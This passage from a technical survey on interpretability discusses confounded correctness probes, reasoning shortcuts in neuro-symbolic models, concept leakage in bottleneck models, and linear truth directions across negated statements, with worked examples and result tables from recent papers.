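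Ordinary correctness probes have this problem too, because whether an answer is correct usually matches whether the model judges it correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four language models answer maths and film questions and then asked each model whether its answer was right. Correctness and the model's judgement conflict when it rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one, such as 197 for 14 × 14. A correctness probe should score the rejected correct answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones. Lu fitted difference-of-means probes using only correctness labels from one subject and tested them on conflicts in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes more often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for this reversed ranking.

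A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer shifts the activation by a vector p and an incorrect one by −p, while an endorsed answer shifts it by q and a rejected one by −q. If correctness and endorsement agree on the fitting examples, the difference of means is w = 2p + 2q. An endorsed wrong answer differs from a rejected correct one by 2q − 2p, so their scores differ by

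(2p + 2q)·(2q − 2p) = 4(|q|² − |p|²).

The probe follows whichever property changes the activations more, regardless of which one the labels describe. Lu studied only questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and kept only confident self-judgements, so the results don't measure how common such conflicts are in normal use.

Researchers can build training data in which the two concepts disagree. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) appends the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trains the probe to predict whether that word fits. With equal numbers of all four combinations of answer (correct or incorrect) and appended word, neither the length of the answer nor the word predicts the label. This doesn't remove Lu's confounder, because a probe that compares the appended word with the model's own assessment of the answer would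 still predict the label whenever that assessment is right.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Koh and colleagues trained their bottleneck model on labels for every concept. Such labels are expensive, and some models learn their concepts from the final answers alone. In *neuro-symbolic* models, which often do this, a neural network predicts concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into an answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but uses concepts that differ from the true ones.

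Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network has swapped the two concepts, so that it reports a red light when it sees a pedestrian and the other way round. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, reuse the concepts under a new rule, that in an emergency the car may proceed if there are no pedestrians. For simplicity, let the car stop in an emergency only for pedestrians:

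| Scene | What the network reports | Ordinary rule: correct / model | Emergency rule: correct / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Neither | Go / go | Go / go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop / stop | Stop / **go** |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop / stop | Go / **stop** |
| Both | Both | Stop / stop | Stop / stop |

Under the ordinary rule, the swapped network chooses the right action in every scene, so even a complete and error-free training set would not reveal the swap. But in an emergency, the network drives at pedestrians and waits at red lights.

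The swap is one of many shortcuts in this example. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues count them by checking, for every map from true concepts to reported concepts, whether the rules still give the right answers. The network must report the clear road as clear, but it can report each of the other three scenes as a pedestrian, a red light or both. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that fit, and 26 of them are wrong. Training on the emergency rule as well reduces the 27 to 4. All four detect pedestrians correctly, but three misreport the light in some scenes with a pedestrian, where neither rule depends on the light.

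### Conditions for recovering the intended concepts

A standard concept bottleneck model also learns the layer that turns concepts into answers, which leaves more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. Without concept labels, a learned concept has no name, so the paper accepts any solution whose concepts match the true ones after reordering or relabelling, provided the last layer undoes the change. It calls every other solution that fits the training answers perfectly a *joint reasoning shortcut*. In the driving example with the ordinary rule, 216 combinations of a concept map and a last layer fit the answers, of which 8 are acceptable and 208 are shortcuts. There were 26 shortcuts when the rule was fixed.

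Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model recovers the intended concepts and the intended last layer if five conditions hold:

- The input determines the true concepts, which rules out photographs too blurred to show the traffic light.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
- When the network is torn between two sets of concepts that imply different answers, the last layer is no more confident than it would be for the clearer of the two.
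- No *deterministic* shortcut exists, meaning one that always reports the same concepts for the same true concepts.
- Training reaches the best possible fit to the answers.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, and whether it is met depends on the task. Adding two handwritten digits meets it when addition is the fixed rule and one network reads both digits, because two sevens must sum to 14 and so the network has to read each as 7. Predicting only whether the sum is odd or even does not meet it, because the network can read every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0 and still get every answer right.

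Their experiments match the theory. On addition, a bottleneck model without concept labels had an F1 score of 0.98 for answers and 0.99 for concepts. On the odd-or-even task, six models scored 0.90 to 0.99 for answers but only 0.07 to 0.49 for concepts. The researchers then tried common remedies that need no concept labels: spreading predictions evenly over the concepts, requiring the concepts to contain enough information to rebuild the image, and encouraging altered copies of an image to produce the same concepts. None of these improved the concept scores, even in combination, although the last reduced the merging of different digits into one concept.

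Concept labels helped, but they weren't always enough to make the answers reliable. In another test of the odd-or-even task, the training data contained no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit the remaining pairs by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, which gives −1 on the missing pairs instead of 1. F1 scores for the answers were:

| Concept labels | Supervision of the last layer | Familiar pairs | Missing pairs |
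|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In the third row, the concepts had labels, but the last layer could still learn a rule that worked only for the concept combinations in the training data.

### Breaking the tie with a few labels

Sometimes a few concept labels are enough. Of the four maps left in the driving example, labelling the concepts in a scene with a pedestrian and a green light rules out two, and labelling a scene with a pedestrian and a red light rules out a third, leaving only one. This assumes that the network treats all scenes of the same type alike.

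*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies how many labels are needed to rule out wrong assignments. In its smallest example, four network outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3 in some order, the first and fourth must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two, and also fixing the first as 0 leaves one. The paper gives four instead of two, which is right only if outputs may share a digit. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible assignments. In the worst case, every ambiguous output needs its own label. Checking whether any wrong assignment remains is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large sets of rules.

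In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) trained networks on final answers plus one labelled image of each digit. Their method considers the digit assignments that fit the answer and favours those in which the images resemble the labelled examples. Average digit accuracy on an addition task was 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method without labelled images. On small sudoku boards it was 99%, compared with 32% for the earlier method, even though that method judged 76% of boards correctly.

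An older method that also uses one labelled image per digit reached 85% and 99% accuracy on the same two tasks, so the benefit isn't specific to the new technique. Its accuracy on the addition task had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over ten runs. Galván-López and colleagues attribute this variation to runs that still fell into shortcuts, so one label per concept reduces the risk of a shortcut but doesn't eliminate it.

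### Whether regularisation settles the question

Jayabahu accepts that logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has exactly one best solution, even when the labels are aliased. One could object that this removes the ambiguity in practice, but the penalty depends on the size of the weights, so the solution it selects depends on how strongly each property shows up in the activations.

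Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, where the first encodes truth as ±1 and the second encodes the prescribed answer as ±3. Ally trials then give activations of (1, 3) for a bit of 1 and (−1, −3) for a bit of 0, and the penalised solution points along (1, 3). On a rival trial with a bit of 1, the activation is (1, −3) and the score is proportional to 1 − 9 = −8. A bit of 0 gives +8, so the truth AUROC is 0. If truth were the larger signal, with ally activations of (3, 1) and (−3, −1), the AUROC would be 1. The labels and the penalty are identical in both cases, and each case has a unique solution.

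The objection is more persuasive if simple solutions tend to be the intended ones. Jayabahu's main comparison offers some support for this. In every model whose ally-fitted probe inverted at the final layer, probes fitted the same way at earlier layers read the truth perfectly. But a builder would need rival trials to know which layers were safe. And in the experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, simplicity favoured the wrong concepts, since a digit's parity is simpler than the digit itself and the networks tended to merge digits.

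*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) points out that some neuro-symbolic models, because they are designed to predict each concept independently, commit to one of several equally good concept assignments without evidence for that choice. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes that models should spread their confidence over the alternatives instead. A car that can't tell pedestrians from red lights would then give each a probability of one half, and its users could see that neither score is reliable.

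## Concept leakage in bottleneck models

Concept labels prevent the mix-up in the driving example by fixing which score stands for pedestrians and which for red lights, but a score can still contain other information. *Concept leakage* is information about the answer that a concept's score contains but the concept's true value does not. A model can leak heavily even when it gets every concept right. People who correct its concepts can't see the leaked information, and that information may become unreliable when the data change.

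### How a score can hold more than its concept

Suppose a bottleneck model has one concept, "red wing", and must tell species A from species B. In both species 80% of birds have a red wing, but the photographs are too blurred to show which ones. The best score is then 0.80 for every bird, so the model can only guess the species.

If the network can recognise the species from the shape of the bird's head, it can give species A a score of 0.81 and species B a score of 0.79. Anyone would read both scores as "yes", but the last layer can identify every bird by computing 300 × (score − 0.80), which is +3 for species A and −3 for species B. Training barely discourages this, because under the logistic loss described earlier, the average concept loss rises from 0.5004 to 0.5007, while the average species loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05.

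Now a birdwatcher corrects the concept score, setting it to 1 for every red-winged bird and 0 for every other bird. For the red-winged birds, the last layer computes 300 × 0.20 = 60 and assigns them all to species A. For the others, it computes −240 and assigns them all to species B. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every correction was right.

Some models use unbounded scores, where "present" has no natural maximum. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to mark a concept "present" by setting its score to the 95th percentile of its normal values, and "absent" by setting it to the 5th. In the example, these scores would be 0.81 and 0.79, and the corrections would do the same damage.

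Mahinpei et al. and Margeloiu et al. first demonstrated leakage in 2021. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al. (2025) trace it to concept lists that omit information in the input relevant to the answer, as often happens in real problems.

### Training methods and hard concepts

Koh and colleagues proposed three ways to train the concept predictor g and the last layer f, and they differ in how leakage can get in:

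| Training | g learns from | f learns from | Route for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept values | f never learns to use fine differences between scores |
| Sequential | Concept labels | g's scores | f can use any pattern in the scores that goes with the answer |
| Joint | Concept labels and answers | g's scores | g can also create such patterns |

Sequentially trained models can leak even though g never sees an answer. If species A's red is a little brighter, a g that has learned only from wing labels may still score it higher, and f can use the difference. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) report in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that Mahinpei and colleagues found sequential models leak about as much as joint ones.

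Joint training minimises

λ × (loss on the concepts) + (loss on the answer),

where λ is a constant that the builder chooses. At λ = 0, nothing ties the scores to their labels. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, models tended to learn the answer poorly or to leak more again.

Another precaution is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, which gives a *hard* model. Scores of 0.81 and 0.79 both become 1, so the leak in the example disappears. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that hard concepts also leak, although less than soft ones. For instance, with many concepts, a jointly trained g could score an unimportant one incorrectly only for species A.

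Hard concepts can also reduce accuracy, because they discard the network's uncertainty. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) compared hard and soft models on CUB, the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have small images in 10 and 100 classes. The hard model's accuracy was lower by 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points respectively. Park's model also uses hard concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together, such as a black crown and a black throat. It identified 72.4% of species correctly on CUB, compared with 67.5% for the soft model. A bottleneck model can therefore gain accuracy without using fine differences between scores.

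### Measuring leakage

Leakage is an amount of information, so researchers measure it with entropy. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a known outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The mutual information I(a; y) is how much learning a reduces that uncertainty.

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as

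I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c the true concept values and ĉ the scores. This is how much the scores reduce the uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the true concepts. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from c and ĉ together, and compare their losses.

Parisini and colleagues use two measures. The *concepts-task leakage* of concept i is

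CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

the extra information that its score contains about the answer. The *interconcept leakage* between concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))),

the extra information that two scores contain about each other.

Suppose the answer is "yes" for half of all inputs, and each of two concepts matches the answer 75% of the time, with independent mismatches. The model scores a concept 0.95 or 0.90 when it is present and 0.10 or 0.05 when it is absent, using the higher number in each pair if the answer is "yes". A threshold of 0.5 then always gives the correct label for both concepts.

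A concept's true value gives 0.189 bits of information about the answer, and its score gives the full 1 bit, so CTL = 1 − 0.189 = 0.811. The two true values share 0.046 bits. The two scores share 1 bit, which is the answer itself, and each has an entropy of 1.811 bits, so ICL = 1/1.811 − 0.046 = 0.51. Makonnen's measure gives 0.67 bits, which is lower than the CTL because it considers both concepts together, and two true values reveal more of the answer than one does. A model can therefore have perfect concept accuracy and still leak a lot by all three measures.

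Parisini and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained models. On a toy dataset, one model got 99.3% of concepts and 99.0% of answers right, and a second got 99.5% and 99.1%. When the researchers replaced every concept score with the concept's true value, the first model was as accurate as a last layer trained on the true values could be, and the second model's accuracy was 30 percentage points lower.

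Across eight datasets, the correlation with this loss from correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. For an older measure, which trains small networks to predict one concept from another's score, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older measure also gave high values to hard, independently trained models, for which both new measures were close to zero. The new measures seem better, but at the low end of their ranges they leave most of the variation in the loss unexplained. Estimating information from limited data is also noisy, and a few of Makonnen and colleagues' estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

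Parisini and colleagues used their measures to look for causes of leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear last layer for a task that needs a nonlinear rule increased it in 7 of 9, because the scores then have to make up for what that layer can't compute.

### Shuffling and swapping concepts

Information measures don't show whether the last layer, f, uses each concept according to its meaning. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) proposes a test for this. A researcher freezes f, gives it the true concept values, and shuffles which concept goes to which input, so that the value for "red wing" might go to the input for "long beak". Accuracy should collapse. If it doesn't, f may be relying on something like the number of concepts present. Comparing the original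 accuracy with the accuracies under many random shuffles gives a p-value. A variant keeps each concept at its own input but shuffles its values among the photographs, which breaks up the combinations of concepts while keeping each concept as common as before.

These tests use true values, so they test only f. To test f and g together, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train several models separately and pair one model's g with another's f. In the two-species example, a second training run might assign 0.79 to species A and 0.81 to species B. Each model would classify every bird correctly on its own, but both swapped pairs would get every bird wrong.

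On artificial images of coloured shapes, models with weak concept supervision behaved much like this. Their accuracy was almost perfect with their own last layer and fell to chance with another model's. The researchers then trained g with five last layers at once and penalised reliance on unreliable concepts, which roughly doubled the accuracy after swapping. On CUB, swapping lowered a standard jointly trained model's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points.

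The CUB result is less reassuring than it looks, because the swap test can detect a private code between one g and one f but not a code that every g and f learned from the labels. Koh and colleagues gave each species a single list of labels by majority vote. That list works as a code for the species, and last layers given the true labels identified the species of at least 98.2% of birds. Any g that recognises the species and outputs its standard list will therefore work with any f.

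### Which models leak on CUB and CIFAR

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how accurately the concepts alone can identify bird species. They trained several classifiers on the attributes annotators had marked in each photograph, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. A plain bottleneck model trained on the species-level labels reached 72.6%. The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, because annotators make mistakes and a photograph contains finer evidence than a yes-or-no mark can record, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

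Saralajew and colleagues also tested a *concept embedding model*, a popular design that computes a score for each concept and also gives f a vector of numbers for it. The model got 76.9% of species right. They could recover the species 69.7% of the time from its scores alone and 75.0% of the time from its vectors. A version trained on the individual annotations got 67.5% right, and they could recover the species 52.2% of the time from its scores and 68.6% of the time from its vectors. The scores that a user sees are therefore only part of the information this design uses.

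The scores also contain a lot of information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues trained networks on concept labels alone and measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the species from the resulting scores. Species accuracy was 72% with a standard network, which can use most or all of the image. It fell to 43% when each concept had to come from a patch 33 pixels wide, and to 16% with 9-pixel patches. Much of the species information therefore seems to come from outside the part of the bird that the concept names. But concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% and 76.2%, so some of the decline reflects worse concept scores. Training the 33-pixel model to predict species as well as concepts raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

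Almudévar and colleagues instead left some known attributes off the concept list. They then measured how much uncertainty about an omitted attribute each model's internal representation removed, beyond what the listed concepts reveal. Their own design, the *minimal* bottleneck model, adds a penalty that pulls each concept's representation towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. The table gives the percentage of uncertainty removed, followed by task accuracy. MPI3D is a collection of images with controlled factors, and its task was to name an object's shape.

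| Model | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Plain bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Concept embedding | 43.2 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 |
| Minimal, strongest penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

Leakage is clearest on MPI3D. Two designs that give f only yes-or-no concept values reached about 24% accuracy, which suggests that the listed concepts alone can't support more. The plain bottleneck model reached 99.9%, so nearly all of its advantage over those designs came from leakage. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, the plain bottleneck removed about as much uncertainty about hidden attributes as an ordinary network with no concepts. The penalty eliminated the leak on MPI3D, but on CIFAR-10 it hardly reduced the leak and still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge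 that leakage is difficult to remove completely on varied images.

If leakage can replace the concepts, a model should also work with concepts unrelated to the task. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, using models that need no human concept labels. These models have a score for each phrase in a list, trained to match the similarity that a vision-language model computes between the phrase and the image. The researchers replaced the relevant phrases with Roman law vocabulary or random strings of letters, and accuracy on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, stayed above 85%.

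In many of these designs, the concept scores are W₁h, where h is the network's representation of the image and W₁ is a matrix of weights. The final layer then computes W₂W₁h, which is a single linear function of h. If there are enough distinct concepts, W₂ can undo whatever W₁ did, and the model works as an ordinary classifier on h.

Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step to the concept predictor, after which irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. This is an improvement, but the 100-class model still reaches about 60% accuracy with meaningless concepts, compared with 1% from guessing. Even in the improved version, accuracy is poor evidence that such a model uses its concepts.

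### Leakage poisoning

In these audits, leakage made a model less interpretable but usually more accurate. After a distribution shift it can do active harm, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call *leakage poisoning*. In a concept embedding model it happens in four steps:

1. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the input x, c⁺(x) for "present" and c⁻(x) for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. It passes p·c⁺(x) + (1 − p)·c⁻(x) to the last layer.
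2. During training, both vectors come to contain details of the image that help to identify the answer, and the last layer learns to use them.
3. A new image is noisy or blurred. The details change, and the last layer receives vectors unlike any in its training data.
4. A person corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. This selects one of the two vectors, but the network computed that vector from the shifted image, so the damage remains.

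Suppose c⁺ has two numbers, where the first marks a red wing and the second is +1 for species A and −1 for species B. Noise adds 3 to the second number, making it 4 for A and 2 for B, so the last layer assigns both species to A. Setting p = 1 confirms the red wing but doesn't change the 4 or the 2. The person can repeat this for every concept without correcting the second number.

Once someone has corrected all the concepts in a plain bottleneck model, its last layer receives the same values for a noisy photograph of a bird as for a clear one, so the noise can't affect its prediction. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments, the plain model's accuracy on noisy and clean images converged as they corrected more concepts. The concept embedding model's accuracy remained clearly lower on noisy images even after they had corrected every concept, and its vectors for noisy and clean images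 still formed separate clusters.

Convergence means only that the shift no longer affects the plain model's accuracy, which may still be low. In the two-species example, full correction gives 50% accuracy on both sharp and blurred photographs.

### The case for leakage

Builders have a good reason to accept leakage, because concept lists are almost never complete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models with all the concepts and with a random subset, 25% of them for CUB and 10% for AwA2, a collection of animal photographs. On unshifted test images, the accuracies in per cent were:

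| Model | CUB, all | CUB, 25% | AwA2, all | AwA2, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| Concept embedding | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |

With short lists, the plain model lost 11 to 15 points, while the concept embedding model lost one or two. Few people would use the plain model if it misidentified so many more birds, so its explanations would go unused. Saralajew and colleagues also accept that leakage can be benign when the concepts are incomplete, as long as researchers find out where the additional accuracy comes from.

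Parisini and colleagues are more sceptical. In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the score for tumour grade may also encode an estimate of spread. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes that estimate too, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade. They add that concept embedding models keep about the same accuracy on CUB when researchers remove up to 90% of the concepts. This is the same kind of robustness that the table shows, but it also suggests that the concepts contribute little to the answer.

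A model can leak information even if correcting its concepts improves its answers. Developers often train concept embedding models with some concepts set to their true values. The model can then learn to put more information about the answer into whichever of a concept's vectors matches the true value, since a correction will select that vector. Parisini and colleagues found this on CUB and one artificial dataset but not on three others. In such a model, a correction improves the answer partly because it selects the vector with more leaked information.

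Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the conflict as a trade-off between two requirements. First, accuracy should not depend on how complete the concept list is, so information must bypass the concepts, even after a correction. Second, a corrected model should do at least as well on any data as the best possible classifier that uses only the corrected concepts, so the bypass must not make predictions worse when the data shift.

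The defence of leakage seems to outweigh the objections for someone who only wants accurate answers on familiar data, but it is much weaker for someone who plans to correct the model when conditions change, as a doctor might with a noisy scan.

### MixCEM's entropy gate

*MixCEM*, the design that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, tries to keep the bypass on familiar inputs and close it on unfamiliar ones. It splits each concept vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a residual r(x) computed from the image:

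c⁺(x) = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x),

and likewise for c⁻. Here H(p) is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability, which the builders first calibrate so that it reflects how often the network is right. If p = 0.95, then H(p) = 0.29 and 71% of the residual gets through. If p = 0.6, then H(p) = 0.97 and only 3% does. A correction changes how the model mixes the two vectors, while the gate keeps using the network's original uncertainty. So on an image that has confused the network, corrected concepts supply vectors that are almost entirely fixed, much as in a plain bottleneck model.

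Two changes to training prepare the last layer for a closed gate. One adds a loss term for predicting the answer from only the fixed parts and the true concepts, and the other randomly removes residuals.

On unshifted images with short concept lists, MixCEM reached 74.5% accuracy on CUB and 88.7% on AwA2, within two points of the concept embedding model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then scattered black and white specks over the test images. With 5% noise and the short CUB list, accuracy before any correction fell from above 74% for both models to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the concept embedding model. The gate therefore did little to protect uncorrected answers.

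MixCEM's benefit appears when people correct its concepts. On noisy AwA2 images with the short list, it improved on the concept embedding model by up to about 48%. On most datasets, its accuracy stayed near or above that of an estimated best classifier that uses only the corrected concepts. No other design with a bypass achieved this. CIFAR-10 was the main exception, possibly because its concept labels come from another model and contain errors. Gains were similar with blurring, lower resolution, and a switch from plain to coloured digits.

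The gate works only if the network becomes less certain on shifted inputs. Concept predictions did become more uncertain in the noise experiments, but a readout can give confident scores to inputs unlike its training data, which leaves the gate open. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that people can't correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable, and that MixCEM doesn't always regain its full accuracy on shifted images when the concept list is short.

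### Concept scores based on the wrong evidence

Leakage concerns the information a concept score contains about the answer. Using the wrong part of the image to predict a concept is a separate fault, called a proxy failure. A hard, independently trained model could have no measurable leakage and still infer "red wing" from the bird's head. This failure would appear as soon as the model was given a bird with a familiar head and an unusual wing. A predictor could also use only the wing and still leak the species through small differences in its score.

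In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues showed examples of concepts, such as leg colour, for which the network used the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues measured the problem with their 33-pixel model, in which each score can be traced to a single patch. The patch was in the right place 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The model mostly used the head for body, wing and tail concepts too. Training on the individual annotations changed the figures to 59% and 46%, so the species-level labels were probably a major cause. They give every bird of a species the same labels, which lets the model predict all of them from the head.

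They also blurred the body part that a concept names. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, compared with about 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and a user who saw only the concept scores would have little idea why.

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, look inside the concept predictor. An image network contains many filters, each responding to a visual pattern. They sort the filters into 16 groups, so that filters in the same group tend to respond together, and compute two numbers. *Group coherence* (GC) is high if the filters in a group all correlate most strongly with the same concept. *Concept coverage* (CC) is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group. The *concept integrity score* is √(GC × CC), which is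 high only if both GC and CC are high.

The score, which combines coherence and coverage, measures something that concept accuracy misses. On CUB, a plain bottleneck model scored 0.50, with a coherence of 0.610 and a coverage of 0.409. A concept embedding model scored 0.36, with a coherence of 0.759 and a coverage of 0.172, even though its concept accuracy was slightly higher, at 91.5% compared with 90.8%. A third model, which Huang and colleagues trained to keep its groups of filters separate, scored 0.62 with a concept accuracy of 90.6%.

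Whether it predicts behaviour under shift is less clear. Huang and colleagues masked the backgrounds of the test images and measured the relative loss of accuracy on the task:

| Dataset | Model | Integrity score | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Plain bottleneck | 0.50 | 44.9% |
| CUB | Concept embedding | 0.36 | 48.5% |
| CUB | Separated groups | 0.62 | 41.5% |
| AwA2 | Plain bottleneck | 0.41 | 40.0% |
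| AwA2 | Concept embedding | 0.35 | 52.1% |
| AwA2 | Separated groups | 0.44 | 28.6% |
| CelebA (faces) | Plain bottleneck | 0.34 | 41.3% |
| CelebA (faces) | Concept embedding | 0.37 | 49.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | Separated groups | 0.40 | 30.4% |

The model with the highest score lost the least on all three datasets, but on CelebA the plain model had the lowest score and only the second-largest loss. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The score also depends on the number of groups, and for the model with separated groups it ranged from 0.69 with 8 groups to 0.38 with 64. A high score also doesn't mean that the filters respond to the right part of the image, because filters that all respond to the head could still form a coherent group for "red wing".

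## Truth directions across kinds of statement and task

A truth probe can depend on something that correlates with truth only in certain kinds of sentence, just as a score for "red wing" can depend on the bird's head. Researchers found an early case involving the word "not".

### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that these classifiers did not generalize from affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", to negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". They also argued that, for conceptual reasons, such methods would probably fail even if language models have beliefs.

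*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the failure with two directions. The general direction separates all true statements from all false ones. The polarity-dependent direction reverses sides for negated statements, so true negated statements lie with false affirmative ones.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for each direction. In the sentences below, the second number amounts to whether the city and the country belong together, ignoring any "not". In case A this number is large, and in case B it is small. A difference-of-means probe fitted on only the two affirmative statements has w = (2, 4) in case A and w = (2, 1) in case B:

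| Statement | Label | Case A: activation | Score | Case B: activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 10 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −10 | (−1, −0.5) | −2.5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | **−6** | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | **6** | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 |

In case A, the probe misclassifies both negated statements, although the first number alone would classify all four statements correctly. The error doesn't show up on the affirmative statements, because for them truth always coincides with "the city and country belong together". Adding the negated statements to the training data separates the two and gives w = (2, 0) in both cases.

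Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several models, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and reached 94% accuracy on simple statements by using both. Vicidomini (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* that the number of directions in small models also depends on the model's knowledge.

### The layer and the model

Both cases can occur at different layers of one model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes classified held-out statements of the same form almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while those from the middle layers worked well.

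They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explains about 38% and the general one about 10%. This is close to case A, where the ratio is 4 to 1 because variance grows with the square of the numbers. At layer 12, each explains about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explains more. Since Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

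They describe the early probes as mainly capturing surface features such as sentence polarity, but polarity alone can't explain the inversion. A probe that registered only the word "not" would give all negated statements the same score, so its AUROC on them would be 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires information about whether the city and the country match.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the negation failure to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B.

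This pattern suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also read the 8B model at about layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a later layer might have given a better result. Size is probably not decisive, since Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer to negated statements in all four of their models, the smallest of which has about 2 billion parameters.

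### Statements that take several steps to check

Negation changes the form of a statement but adds little work. Poulis and colleagues also built a ladder of tasks that take more and more steps to check:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
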